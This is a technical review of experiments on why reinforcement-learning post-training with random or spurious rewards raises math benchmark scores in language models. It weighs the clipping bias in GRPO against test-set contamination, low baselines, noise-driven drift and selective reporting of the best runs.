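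Other researchers have treated the question as open. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists clipping as one of three competing explanations. The other two are the strength of the starting model and the contamination of its training data with test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes contamination as the main cause. Two months before the firmer abstract appeared, Chen and colleagues had rerun the comparison and found that accuracy often improved without clipping.

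## Later experiments that contradict the ablation

Two other groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and did not get the consistent gain that Shao and colleagues found with clipping. In *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), accuracy rose with one random seed and fell with another. Chen and colleagues copied most of the original settings and found that clipped runs could decline, while unclipped runs often improved.

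### Four algorithms on the same random rewards

Random rewards make the true policy gradient zero, so Oertell and colleagues expected an algorithm that follows this gradient to leave accuracy flat when averaged over seeds. They tested four algorithms on MATH, a dataset of competition problems.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the plain policy gradient, with an advantage equal to a rollout's reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. REBEL compares pairs of responses and fits the policy so that one gains probability relative to the other in proportion to the difference in their rewards. With random rewards, this difference averages zero for every pair, so the best fit over many pairs is an unchanged policy. The other two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, both use clipping.

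RLOO and REBEL improved accuracy with true rewards but left it flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO raised or lowered accuracy considerably with random rewards.

Oertell and colleagues suspect that heuristics such as clipping and normalisation are responsible for the bias. Normalisation can't cause a bias when rewards are random, because dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves the average advantage at zero. It does make GRPO's advantages about twice as large as RLOO's when rewards are coin flips, but Adam would mostly cancel this constant factor. That leaves clipping as the main difference between the two formulas. The number of updates may also differ, since RLOO's formula is exact only on fresh rollouts. If the RLOO runs made one update per batch and the GRPO runs made several, RLOO's flat curves could be partly due to less training.

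The cleanest result comes from a two-armed bandit problem, where the policy only chooses between two options. Both options had the same expected reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, showed no such tendency.

The clipping bias would produce this result. Suppose the two options have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and noise moves the less likely one up or down by 0.08. At 0.38, it is above the clip range, and the bias pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.236, in units of μ. At 0.22, it is below the range, and the bias pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The downward push is stronger, so the more likely option gains on average.

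The bandit result supports the existence of the bias, while the language-model runs are evidence against the claim that it reliably improves accuracy. Both can be true because the bias favours whichever behaviour is currently more likely. If early noise makes a useful behaviour less likely than its alternative, the bias starts working against it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses, which is not far from half, so a little noise could make code the less likely choice on some prompts. Runs with different seeds would then come to favour different behaviours.

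### Rerunning the original comparison

Chen and colleagues followed the original setup much more closely. They kept its group size, clip range and other main settings, and ran several independent trials with and without clipping.

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | MATH |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
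| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| GRPO with clipping | consistent gains | sometimes declined | up or down by seed |
| Without clipping | no average gain, very variable | often improved | flat (RLOO and REBEL) |

The clipped runs are a bigger problem for the original account than the unclipped ones. Shao and colleagues had already seen some unclipped runs reach high accuracy, so more examples only make such runs look less exceptional. But their case for clipping depends on clipping making the gain reliable, which it did not do here.

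Runs with the same reported batch size can have different training schedules. The original runs used 128 rollouts in each update and made eight updates from every batch of 1,024 rollouts. Chen and colleagues also report a batch size of 128, but they don't say how many updates they made from each batch of rollouts. If their 128 refers to prompts instead of rollouts, each batch would contain 2,048 rollouts.

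The prompts may also differ, but the two papers disagree about whether the original one asked the model to put its final answer in a box. Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of verl, an open-source training framework, which includes this instruction, and they write that the original experiments left it out. Shao and colleagues say they used Qwen's official system prompt, which they say includes it. Their evaluation followed the defaults of another framework, OpenRLHF. They also found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to wording that even an irrelevant prompt could give it high accuracy before training. A small difference in prompts could therefore change how much room the model had to improve.

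Results on other models don't depend on clipping in a simple way either. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 11 points without clipping before its gradients exploded, but it also improved with clipping when allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Clipping seems to have helped this model keep its initial gain, though it wasn't needed to produce it. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved during its early epochs on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains with clipping, although Shao and colleagues had seen it improve slowly.

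Oertell and colleagues changed more of the setup, capping responses at 1,024 tokens and using a learning rate one-fifth as large. The lower rate should make clipping much rarer. Chen and colleagues measured an average clip activation rate of about 0.1% at the original learning rate. If log-ratios were normally distributed and all the clipped tokens were above the upper limit, that limit would be about three standard deviations from the mean, or about fifteen with steps one-fifth as large. Real ratios probably have more extreme values than this assumes, but clipping is still not an obvious explanation for large swings at the lower learning rate.

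### How small is the clipping correction?

Chen and colleagues also argue that the bias is too small to matter, because the unclipped objective is at least 17 times as large as the upper clip's correction.

With the smallest token probability set at 10⁻⁶, no ratio in their calculation can exceed 1.65, so a token can pass the upper limit of 1.2 by at most 0.45. They bound the average correction using the square root of the 0.1% activation rate, or 0.032. A simpler bound uses the rate itself. If 0.1% of tokens exceed the limit by at most 0.45, and no advantage is larger than 3.87, the average correction is at most

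0.001 × 0.45 × 3.87 ≈ 0.0017 per token

The unclipped objective averages at least 0.94 per token in absolute value, about 540 times the size of the correction. On these assumptions, the correction is even smaller than Chen and colleagues claim.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. Changing the smallest probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the value the paper uses elsewhere, raises the largest possible ratio from 1.65 to 148. The formula then guarantees only that the unclipped objective is at least 0.002 times the correction, which is too weak to be useful. The formula also treats the optimiser's learning rate as a step size for the logits. If that were accurate, only tokens with a probability below about three in a million could pass the upper limit, but in real training, as noted earlier, the upper clip often acts on ordinary words.

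A more basic problem is that the comparison uses the value of the objective, while training depends on its gradient. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so a 4,096-token rollout with an advantage of +1 has an unclipped sum of 4,096. Subtracting the advantage from each token's term would reduce that sum to zero without changing any gradient. Nearly all of the large quantity in the comparison is a constant like this, which doesn't affect training.

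The share of clipped tokens is also a poor guide to how much clipping affects the gradient. Raising a token's logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by 1 − π times that amount, where π is the token's probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1, so clipping one token of the second kind can affect the gradient as much as clipping 90 of the first.

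The correction also differs from PPO's actual clipping bias, which arises because clipping is one-sided. The correction applies to advantages of either sign, so it averages to zero.

### Drift against noise

A small bias can still matter if its direction stays the same across updates. Suppose each update changes a quantity that affects accuracy, such as the log-odds of writing code. The bias adds a constant b to each change, and noise adds a random amount with standard deviation s. After n updates, the bias has changed the quantity by n·b, while the noise has typically changed it by s·√n. These amounts are equal when n = (s/b)².

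With eight updates per step, this gives:

| Steps | Updates | Smallest b/s at which drift matches noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 1/20 |
| 300 | 2,400 | 1/49 |
| 650 | 5,200 | 1/72 |

The earlier estimate showed that a bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would soon accumulate to match it. Even the stricter figure of 540 doesn't show that the bias is negligible. If 540 were the ratio of noise to bias in a single rollout, the accumulated bias would equal the accumulated noise after 540², or roughly 290,000, rollouts. The original schedule produces that many in about 285 steps, close to the length of the main runs.

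This defence of the clipping account works only if b refers to the imbalance between upward and downward pulls, because these can cancel from one batch to the next. That imbalance is smaller than the whole bias.

If the argument is right, the drift should overtake the noise as training continues, and runs with different seeds should increasingly agree. For nearly all clipped runs to improve within 200 steps, the drift would need to be about twice the noise by then, which requires b to be at least one-twentieth of s. The original runs are consistent with a drift this strong. Chen and colleagues and Oertell and colleagues got mixed results, which suggests that the drift was weaker in their setups, or that the more likely behaviour was not always the more accurate one.

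Researchers could measure b and s directly. Since random rewards don't depend on the responses, they could keep one set of rollouts, redraw the coin-flip rewards thousands of times, and average the gradient with and without clipping at each of the eight updates. That would replace a loose bound with an estimate in the directions that matter.

Noise can produce a steady drift even when its average gradient is zero. In Mao and colleagues' general formula, the average change in a smooth measure of behaviour depends on the variance of the gradient and the curvature of that measure. In the earlier two-option example, symmetric noise in the log-odds made the unlikely option more likely on average.

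Such noise therefore tends to increase rare behaviours and reduce common ones. That could explain average gains in models that start with low accuracy, but not the consistent rise in Qwen's code use from 65% to above 90%. A bias towards behaviour that is already likely, such as the clipping bias, explains that rise better.

### Large gains with the clip inactive

The 2026 experiments by Mao and colleagues show that a model can gain a great deal when clipping never acts. In one study they trained three checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in the original training, on synthetic arithmetic. Each group received a single update. Across all 55 runs and 27,500 steps of this study, no token's ratio was outside 0.8 to 1.2. The runs with random rewards throughout gave these results:

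| Checkpoint | Groups of 4: gains above 10 points | Average change | Groups of 8: gains above 10 points | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | 1 of 5 runs | +7.5 | 0 of 5 runs | +0.8 |
| 5 billion tokens later | 2 of 5 runs | +8.9 | 0 of 5 runs | −4.0 |
| 50 billion tokens later | 2 of 5 runs | +13.8 | 0 of 5 runs | −6.1 |

The best run went from 16.0% to 85.5%. The contrast between the columns may be luck, because an earlier sweep of 1,224 runs found almost the same share of gains for both group sizes, 11.4% and 10.9%. If the contrast is real, it would suggest that noise causes the gains, since smaller groups make the update noisier.

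These runs contained another possible source of bias, a reference term with a weight of 0.01 that lowers the log-probability of every sampled token. Its effect would roughly cancel on average if the trainer sampled from the model's full distribution, but the trainer sampled only from the most likely tokens at each position, which together hold 95% of the probability. The term therefore tends to move probability towards the unlikely tokens that the trainer never sampled. Clipping tends to favour likely tokens, so the reference term is not a substitute for clipping.

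Mao and colleagues ran a separate experiment without the reference term, the ratio or the clip. They generated responses in advance from two OLMo-2 checkpoints, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same data. The expected gradient was exactly zero at every update. The later checkpoint's score, when it trained on its own stored responses, still rose from 13.5% to an average of 27.2% over 16 runs. Thirteen runs finished higher than they started and two finished lower. The average gain of 13.7 points is more than three standard errors above zero, based on the spread of the individual scores.

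This is strong evidence that neither clipping nor any other bias in the expected gradient is necessary for an average gain. It is weaker evidence of how much mathematical ability improved, because the main scoring rule accepted a correct number in almost any format. Under a strict rule that required the requested answer line, average accuracy fell from 7.0% to 2.8%. When the scorer ignored any new question the model wrote after its answer, the later checkpoint still gained, but the earlier checkpoint's accuracy on the same responses dropped from 41.5% to 21.2%.

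A newer model, a late checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B, also rose from 30.0% to an average of 47.7% over eight runs, with individual final scores from 4% to 90%. None of the 32 runs with SmolLM2, a smaller model from Hugging Face, gained more than 10 points. In this group of experiments, ratios left the clip range in only 46 of 40,000 steps.

Gains did not always last. In 96 random-reward runs on checkpoints from the later phase of OLMo-2's training, 35 reached 50% accuracy at some scheduled evaluation, but only 15 were still at 50% or higher at the end. A study that reported each run's best score would therefore count more than twice as many successes as one that reported the final score. This matters when comparing training curves from different groups, especially for unclipped runs that may collapse later.

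### Prompts and a failure in a strong model

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested whether the training prompts could explain the conflicting results. They drew each reward uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of flipping a coin. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on 100 mathematics problems from DeepScaleR. When trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, a set of competition problems. Entropy stayed low with the mathematics prompts but jumped at the first step with the WildChat prompts.

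The mathematics result reproduces the original gain under somewhat different conditions, while the other result shows that even this model doesn't always improve. But the two sets of prompts differed in size as well as subject, and training on a smaller set repeats each problem more often. The comparison also didn't vary the clip, so it can't show whether clipping caused either the gain or the difference in entropy.

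Clay and colleagues suggest that likely responses receive more rewards by chance because the model samples them more often during training. Like the accuracy argument discussed at the start, this explanation omits the penalties, which likely responses also receive more often.

Their results for OLMo 3 are harder to explain by the strengthening of likely behaviour. A version fine-tuned on example responses scored 86% on GSM8K before random-reward training. After 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts, it scored about 32%, although its entropy had fallen slightly. Scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. If training only made the model's usual answers more likely, a model that was right 86% of the time should have improved, or at least lost little accuracy. Training must have changed which answers were likely, and this change could not be detected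 from the low entropy.

### What remains in dispute

Chen and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2026, but Shao and colleagues still give clipping as their explanation. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

Part of the dispute is over what "meaningful learning signal" means. Chen and colleagues deny that clipping provides one, and they are right if the phrase means information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues don't claim that clipping provides this information, only that it strengthens the model's existing behaviors, some of which happen to raise scores. Clipping can do this without any information about correctness.

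The results conflict for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with several updates per batch. In the original runs, the model improved consistently with clipping but did not improve on average without it. The later runs often showed the reverse. The two groups may have used different prompts or schedules, or too few runs to distinguish a real effect from chance. If the standard deviation of final scores across seeds were 10 points, six runs per setting could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 16 runs per setting, or more than 40 if the scores varied as widely as in the OLMo-2 experiment with stored responses.

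Results on uncontaminated problems also conflict. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found no steady improvement when it trained Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic with random rewards, but Mao and colleagues found large gains in some models on synthetic arithmetic. Much of the difference may come from the word "steady", since many of the gains Mao and colleagues found were temporary or limited to a few seeds.

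The 2026 experiments show that random rewards can raise scores without clipping. They leave open how much clipping adds when it is active, because none of them compares training with and without clipping in a newer model while keeping several updates per batch.

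## Other ways random rewards can raise a score

Besides clipping, researchers have proposed that the gains could come from a starting score measured too low, memorised test problems, luck, or the strength of the starting model. Most of these explanations rely on something the model could already do. Something in training must still bring it out, and the clipping bias is one candidate.

### Low baselines and formatting

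Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training depends heavily on how the question is presented. Shao and colleagues' baseline of 49.4% uses the model's default prompt. The same model scored 68.8% with meaningless filler text as the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found a similar gap by removing the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Score |
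|---|---|
| Default prompt | 49.4% |
| Chat template, second evaluation | 50.6% |
| Response forced to begin with a promise to use Python | 64.4% |
| Meaningless filler text | 68.8% |
| No chat template | 72.2% |
| After training on random rewards | 70.8% |
| After training on true rewards | 78.5% |

The two template figures come from *Reasoning or Memorization?* and the rest from Shao and colleagues, so differences of a point or two mean little. But training with random rewards clearly did not raise the model's score above what it could already get with a different prompt, while training with true rewards raised it about six points above that.

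The baseline may be low because the base model learned from plain text and had never seen the template. Training would then give it practice at answering inside the template, whatever the rewards are. The instruction-tuned version fits this explanation. It had already learned the template and scores only 1.4 points lower with it than without it (82.2% against 83.6%), and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that it gained very little from spurious rewards.

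Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official Qwen figures and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the properly evaluated starting model. Better answer extraction, the recommended sampling temperature, a longer output limit or a few worked examples in the prompt could recover much of the difference without any training. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of the official scores rely on worked examples, which makes the comparison a little unfair to models tested without them.

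An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that training can raise a math score even when the prompts contain no math problems. They trained a late checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, but replaced the problem with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23% in any run. The model can't have practised solving problems in the first case, but it could have settled into a useful way of responding to a math instruction.

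Formatting doesn't explain what pushes the model towards the better style, since a random reward is as likely to penalise a well-formatted response as to reward it. Clipping could push the model that way if the better style is already more common, and noise could do so in some runs. If noise is enough, unclipped runs should sometimes climb to the same level as clipped ones and stop there. Chen and colleagues report roughly this pattern. However tightly they set the clip, their successful runs ended near 70%, which is close to the untrained model's score without a template.

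Shao and colleagues reply that their findings about code reasoning hold across prompts, even though the starting score changes. The two explanations, better formatting and more code, may also partly describe the same change, since the Python prompt in the table adds 15 points without any training.

### Memorised test problems

MATH-500 is an old public benchmark, and copies of its problems and solutions have been online for years. If a model saw them in pretraining, a higher score may mean better recall. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this by showing models only the first part of each problem and checking whether they could write the rest word for word, and whether they gave the right answer anyway. With the first 60% of each problem, the results were:

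| Model and test set | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |

AIME 2025 and the version of LiveMathBench used here are both newer than Qwen. The model could complete half of the MATH-500 problems exactly but almost none of the new ones, so it had very likely seen the MATH-500 problems before.

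The gains from spurious rewards shrink on new problems too. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, all the rewards other than true ones changed its score by between -0.4 and +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 problems, so this evidence is at most suggestive.

For a cleaner test, *Reasoning or Memorization?* generated a new dataset called RandomCalculation. A program combines integers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with between 1 and 20 arithmetic steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact match is rare. The true reward therefore gives partial credit:

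r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Half the credit depends on the absolute error and half on the relative error.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on 5-step and 10-step problems and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With coin-flip rewards, training was unstable. Any improvement was small and faded as the problems went from 5 steps to 10.

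This result is consistent with contamination, but also with other explanations. On long decimal arithmetic, a model can't rely on remembered answers, but it also loses most of the benefit of a better style. For example, a model that writes Python without running it still has to guess the output, which is hard for a ten-step decimal calculation. A fairer comparison would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500.

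Contamination is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. Mao and colleagues saw large gains on newly generated word problems, although OLMo-2 had probably been trained on similar ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes from the same possibly contaminated family as the 7B model, but Chen and colleagues could not get similar gains from it.

### The search for a memory circuit

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version trained on spurious rewards, and copied activations from the trained model into the original, layer by layer, to see where this made the original answer correctly. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers think store facts, worked better than copying that of the attention heads. Recovery of correct answers stayed high up to layers 18 to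 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. They conclude that the middle layers trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could also raise or lower the score on contaminated problems by scaling particular neurons up or down.

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprise per token. On MATH-500, the model's perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the full text including the problem. So the model became more confident about the answers but worse at predicting the problems.

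The paper's evidence about random rewards is weaker than its framing suggests. The perplexity measurements come from training that rewarded wrong answers. Such rewards depend on the response, so they can push the model in a consistent direction even without clipping. Yan and colleagues also treat a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include problems it solved by switching to code or formatting its answer properly. MinervaMath, one of their two main contaminated benchmarks, shows little sign of leakage in the partial-problem test, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of its problems exactly.

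Accuracy rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as an uncontaminated control. The gains came on the same problems under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They tentatively attribute this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had.

### Contamination and clipping together

*Reasoning or Memorization?* combines contamination with the clipping account, though the two are often presented as rivals. It uses the derivation by Shao and colleagues and argues that the already likely behaviour clipping amplifies is the recall of memorised answers. On MATH-500, the model already gives the digits of the right answer a high probability, so the bias favours them. On ten-step arithmetic, a typical digit has a probability of about 0.5, so its clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6. The paper predicts that random updates will keep the probability between these limits, where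 the average gradient is zero.

The combination is reasonable, but this argument for it has a flaw. A token at 0.5 leaves the clip range after a smaller logit change than one at 0.85, so updates too small to move the first token out of the range won't move the second out either. The better reason to expect no preference at 0.5 is that the two clip limits are equally far from it.

The measured probabilities are also hard to interpret. They are the probabilities of digits in the trained model's own responses, given all the preceding text. After a complete derivation, the final number is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on the problem. If the digits were already likely before training, making them likelier can't add many correct answers. The gain would have to come from earlier choices, such as whether to begin a familiar solution.

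Researchers could test the memory and clipping explanations against each other by varying the benchmark and the clip separately. If noise alone can bring out memorised solutions, scores on contaminated problems should rise with or without the clip. If clipping amplifies those solutions, scores should rise on average only when the problems are contaminated and the clip is active. A gain on new problems with the clip off would need a different explanation, and Mao and colleagues have already found such gains in OLMo-2.

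### Random drift and the choice of run

Noise alone can raise a model's score in some runs, and how far it moves the model depends on the model's current state. Mao and colleagues prove that, without clipping, the covariance of the random-reward gradient is proportional to the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's response probabilities are to its parameters. For a choice between two options controlled by one logit, the Fisher information is p·(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option, so it falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0.0475 when one option has a probability of 0.95.

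Plain gradient noise therefore moves an uncertain policy more than a confident one. A policy that drifts into a consistent habit will tend to keep it for a while. If the habit is a good one, the training curve fluctuates, rises and then levels off, which looks like learning. Shao and colleagues describe curves of this shape. However, the same effect would also preserve a bad habit, and Adam weakens the effect by enlarging small gradients.

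Reporting choices can turn this drift into an apparent gain. Suppose training has no effect on the average score, but final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then:

| What is reported | Average apparent gain |
|---|---|
| Final score, averaged over all runs | 0 points |
| Best final score of three runs | 8.5 points |
| Best checkpoint of one run | 8 points |
| Best checkpoint across three runs | 13 points |

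The checkpoint figures come from modeling the score as an unbiased random walk that is evaluated often. Real scores have a minimum and a maximum, but the size of the effect is realistic.

Selecting the run with the best test score also introduces information about the correct answers. A random reward contains no such information, but Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing the best of eight runs can add up to three bits, and a single bit is enough to choose a good model over a useless one.

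Without clipping, drift should make results vary widely, with a few excellent runs and an average that barely changes. This matches what Shao and colleagues saw when they removed clipping. Drift alone doesn't explain their repeated runs with clipping, which improved consistently. It also doesn't fully explain the OLMo-2 runs on stored responses, where zero-mean updates raised the average score.

In 2020, before GRPO, Choshen and colleagues studied policy gradients in machine translation and argued that some of the gains came from making likely tokens even likelier, and had little to do with the reward. For example, with a constant positive reward and no baseline, every sampled token gains probability, so the model is more likely to sample it again. GRPO rules out this exact case because equal rewards give zero advantages. Shao and colleagues cite the work among earlier suggestions that reinforcement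 learning mostly brings out what a model can already do.

### Reward misalignment and model strength

Chen and colleagues observe that stronger models improve more often under random rewards and have smoother training curves. They attribute both to how often the rewards are wrong.

Take a group of G responses, of which C are correct and W are wrong. True rewards would give 1 to every correct response and 0 to every wrong one. After subtracting the group's mean, the correct responses would together receive C·W/G, which is the ideal push towards correct answers. Random rewards make two kinds of mistake. They reward f of the wrong responses and fail to reward g of the correct ones. Chen and colleagues call the resulting loss of push the damage, and their definition simplifies to

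damage = (C·f + W·g) / G

On average, f is W/2 and g is C/2, so the expected damage is C·W/G. Its variance is C·W/(4G). For groups of 16:

| Correct responses | Ideal push | Expected damage | Average push left | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |

The expected damage always equals the ideal push, so on average none of that push towards correct answers remains, however strong the model is. A strong model has less damage only because true rewards would have pushed it less. The damage is also symmetric, so it is the same for a model with 4 correct responses out of 16 as for one with 12.

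Chen and colleagues refine the argument by separating groups with more wrongly rewarded responses from groups with more wrongly unrewarded ones. For strong models, the first kind accounts for a smaller share of the damage, mostly because a strong model has more correct responses that can miss a reward. With 12 correct and 4 wrong responses, random rewards leave 6 correct responses unrewarded on average, with damage of 0.25 each, and reward 2 wrong ones, with damage of 0.75 each. Each kind of mistake adds up to 1.5, and the two totals are equal for any mix of correct and wrong responses.

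The theoretical model explains why the curves are smooth, but not why scores improve. The random push is largest when half the responses are correct and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, so a language model at 90% should have smaller swings, both up and down, than one at 50%.

The calculation doesn't involve clipping, so the model predicts the same pattern with the clip on or off. This fits the mixed results that Chen and colleagues got in both settings. It is also consistent with their finding that R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained more than the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. However, these two models differ in much more than accuracy, and the OLMo 3 model that Clay and colleagues trained started out strong but lost most of its accuracy.

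The experiment with stored responses by Mao and colleagues tests the role of the model more directly. Both OLMo-2 checkpoints trained on the same responses and rewards, so the number of mistaken rewards was the same for both:

| Source of the responses | Gain of earlier checkpoint | Gain of later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

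Each figure is an average over 16 runs. The later checkpoint gained more from either set, including responses written by a model that was right only 2.5% of the time. In one run on those responses, its score rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The training responses were equally accurate for both learners, so their accuracy can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. The experiment doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' calculation, which concerns models that train on their own fresh responses, but it does show that something else about the learner matters.

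### Model-task alignment

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mirage or Method?* that random rewards help when a model is already good at the type of task. They measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and call a high value "strong model-task alignment". They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic problems, including parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

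| Model and task | Alignment | Before | After random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Operation | strong | 27.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Counterfactual | strong | 17.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | strong | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5% | 26.8% |
| Qwen, BBH (multi-step reasoning) | weak | 45.2% | 32.7% |
| Qwen, SynLogic (synthetic puzzles) | weak | 1.5% | 10.2% |

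The Operation results are the most useful for the contamination debate. Neither model could complete any truncated Operation problem exactly, yet both improved on Operation. Llama got worse on MATH-500, though, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the model family.

The pattern has exceptions, such as Qwen's gain of almost 9 points on SynLogic despite weak alignment. The table doesn't report variation across seeds, so some of these changes may be noise. Formatting could explain part of the rest. When Wu and colleagues rewarded only the format of the answer, Llama gained 8.4 points on Operation, nearly as much as with random rewards. Qwen gained 14.5 points on MATH-500, compared with 16.7 with random rewards. On Operation, however, Qwen gained only 10.0 points with format rewards, compared with 26.4 with random rewards.

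Wu and colleagues did not test whether these gains depend on clipping. Their settings made clipping less likely than the original settings did. They used an upper limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2, and their batch size of 128 with mini-batches of 64 suggests two updates per batch instead of eight.

Alignment and clipping predict different results on some tasks. Pass@k is high whenever a correct answer appears among the samples, even if the model usually gives a wrong one. The clipping bias favours what the model usually does. When correct answers are available but uncommon, strong alignment predicts a gain, while amplifying the usual answer should lower the score. Qwen's rise from 17.2% to 30.8% on Counterfactual problems looks like the gain that alignment predicts, unless training amplified a common method that only sometimes led to the right answer.

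## Changing the clip to reduce the bias

Several changes to GRPO remove the clipping bias or shrink it, although researchers designed most of them for other reasons. To compare them, let k₊ be the share of a token's gradient that a rule keeps when the advantage is positive, and k₋ the share it keeps when the advantage is negative. Averaging over random rewards as before gives an expected gradient of

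μ·(k₊ − k₋)·∇ρ

For the standard clip, k₊ − k₋ is 1 below the clip range, 0 inside it and −1 above it. A clipping rule is unbiased at every ratio where it treats positive and negative advantages the same way.

### One update per batch

Updating once per batch removes the bias, but the trainer gets fewer updates from the same rollouts. Sampling in smaller batches would restore the number of updates, but the trainer would have to wait for the longest response in every batch. *DAPO* notes that the longest responses usually dominate generation time when sampling and training alternate.

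The number of updates can also depend on the software. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, point out that verl splits a batch into mini-batches while TRL, another popular framework, does not. The same recipe can therefore produce clipping in verl but not in TRL.

Clipping can bias even a single update. Many systems sample with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* finds that this mismatch makes the ratios of unlikely tokens very volatile. If the ratio uses the sampler's probabilities, some tokens can start outside the clip range.

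*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which this mismatch causes a constant reward to move the policy. Random rewards in GRPO avoid that problem because their average advantage is zero at every position.

### No clip

Without a clip, k₊ and k₋ are both 1, so the clipping bias is zero at every ratio. However, training can become unstable, as in the unclipped Llama run that collapsed.

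*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* studied this danger with true rewards by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable method should therefore approach 100% accuracy. Each batch had 512 rollouts and four updates. Without a clip, the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities grew until performance collapsed.

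A restriction that affected at most 0.5% of updates prevented the collapse. It removed the gradient only when the advantage was negative and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. Under random rewards, the 0.5 threshold would leave an upward push on the affected tokens' probabilities. Only a token that started with a probability of at least 0.5 can lose that much, so the remaining bias would be rare but would favour tokens that were likely at the start of the batch.

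### A higher upper limit

*DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The expected objective is then flat from 0.8 to 1.28, a range a fifth wider than before. A token's ratio can't reach the upper limit if its probability under the old policy is above a threshold, which falls from 1/1.2 (about 0.83) to 1/1.28 (about 0.78).

Because the cutoff is lower, more of the likely tokens escape downward pushes, which on its own would strengthen the preference for likely tokens. But *DAPO*'s change also moves the upper limit further away for unlikely tokens, and this matters more. A token at 0.02 now needs a logit increase of 0.25 to reach its upper limit, up from 0.19, while its lower limit is still 0.23 away. The lower limit is now nearer than the upper limit for tokens of every probability.

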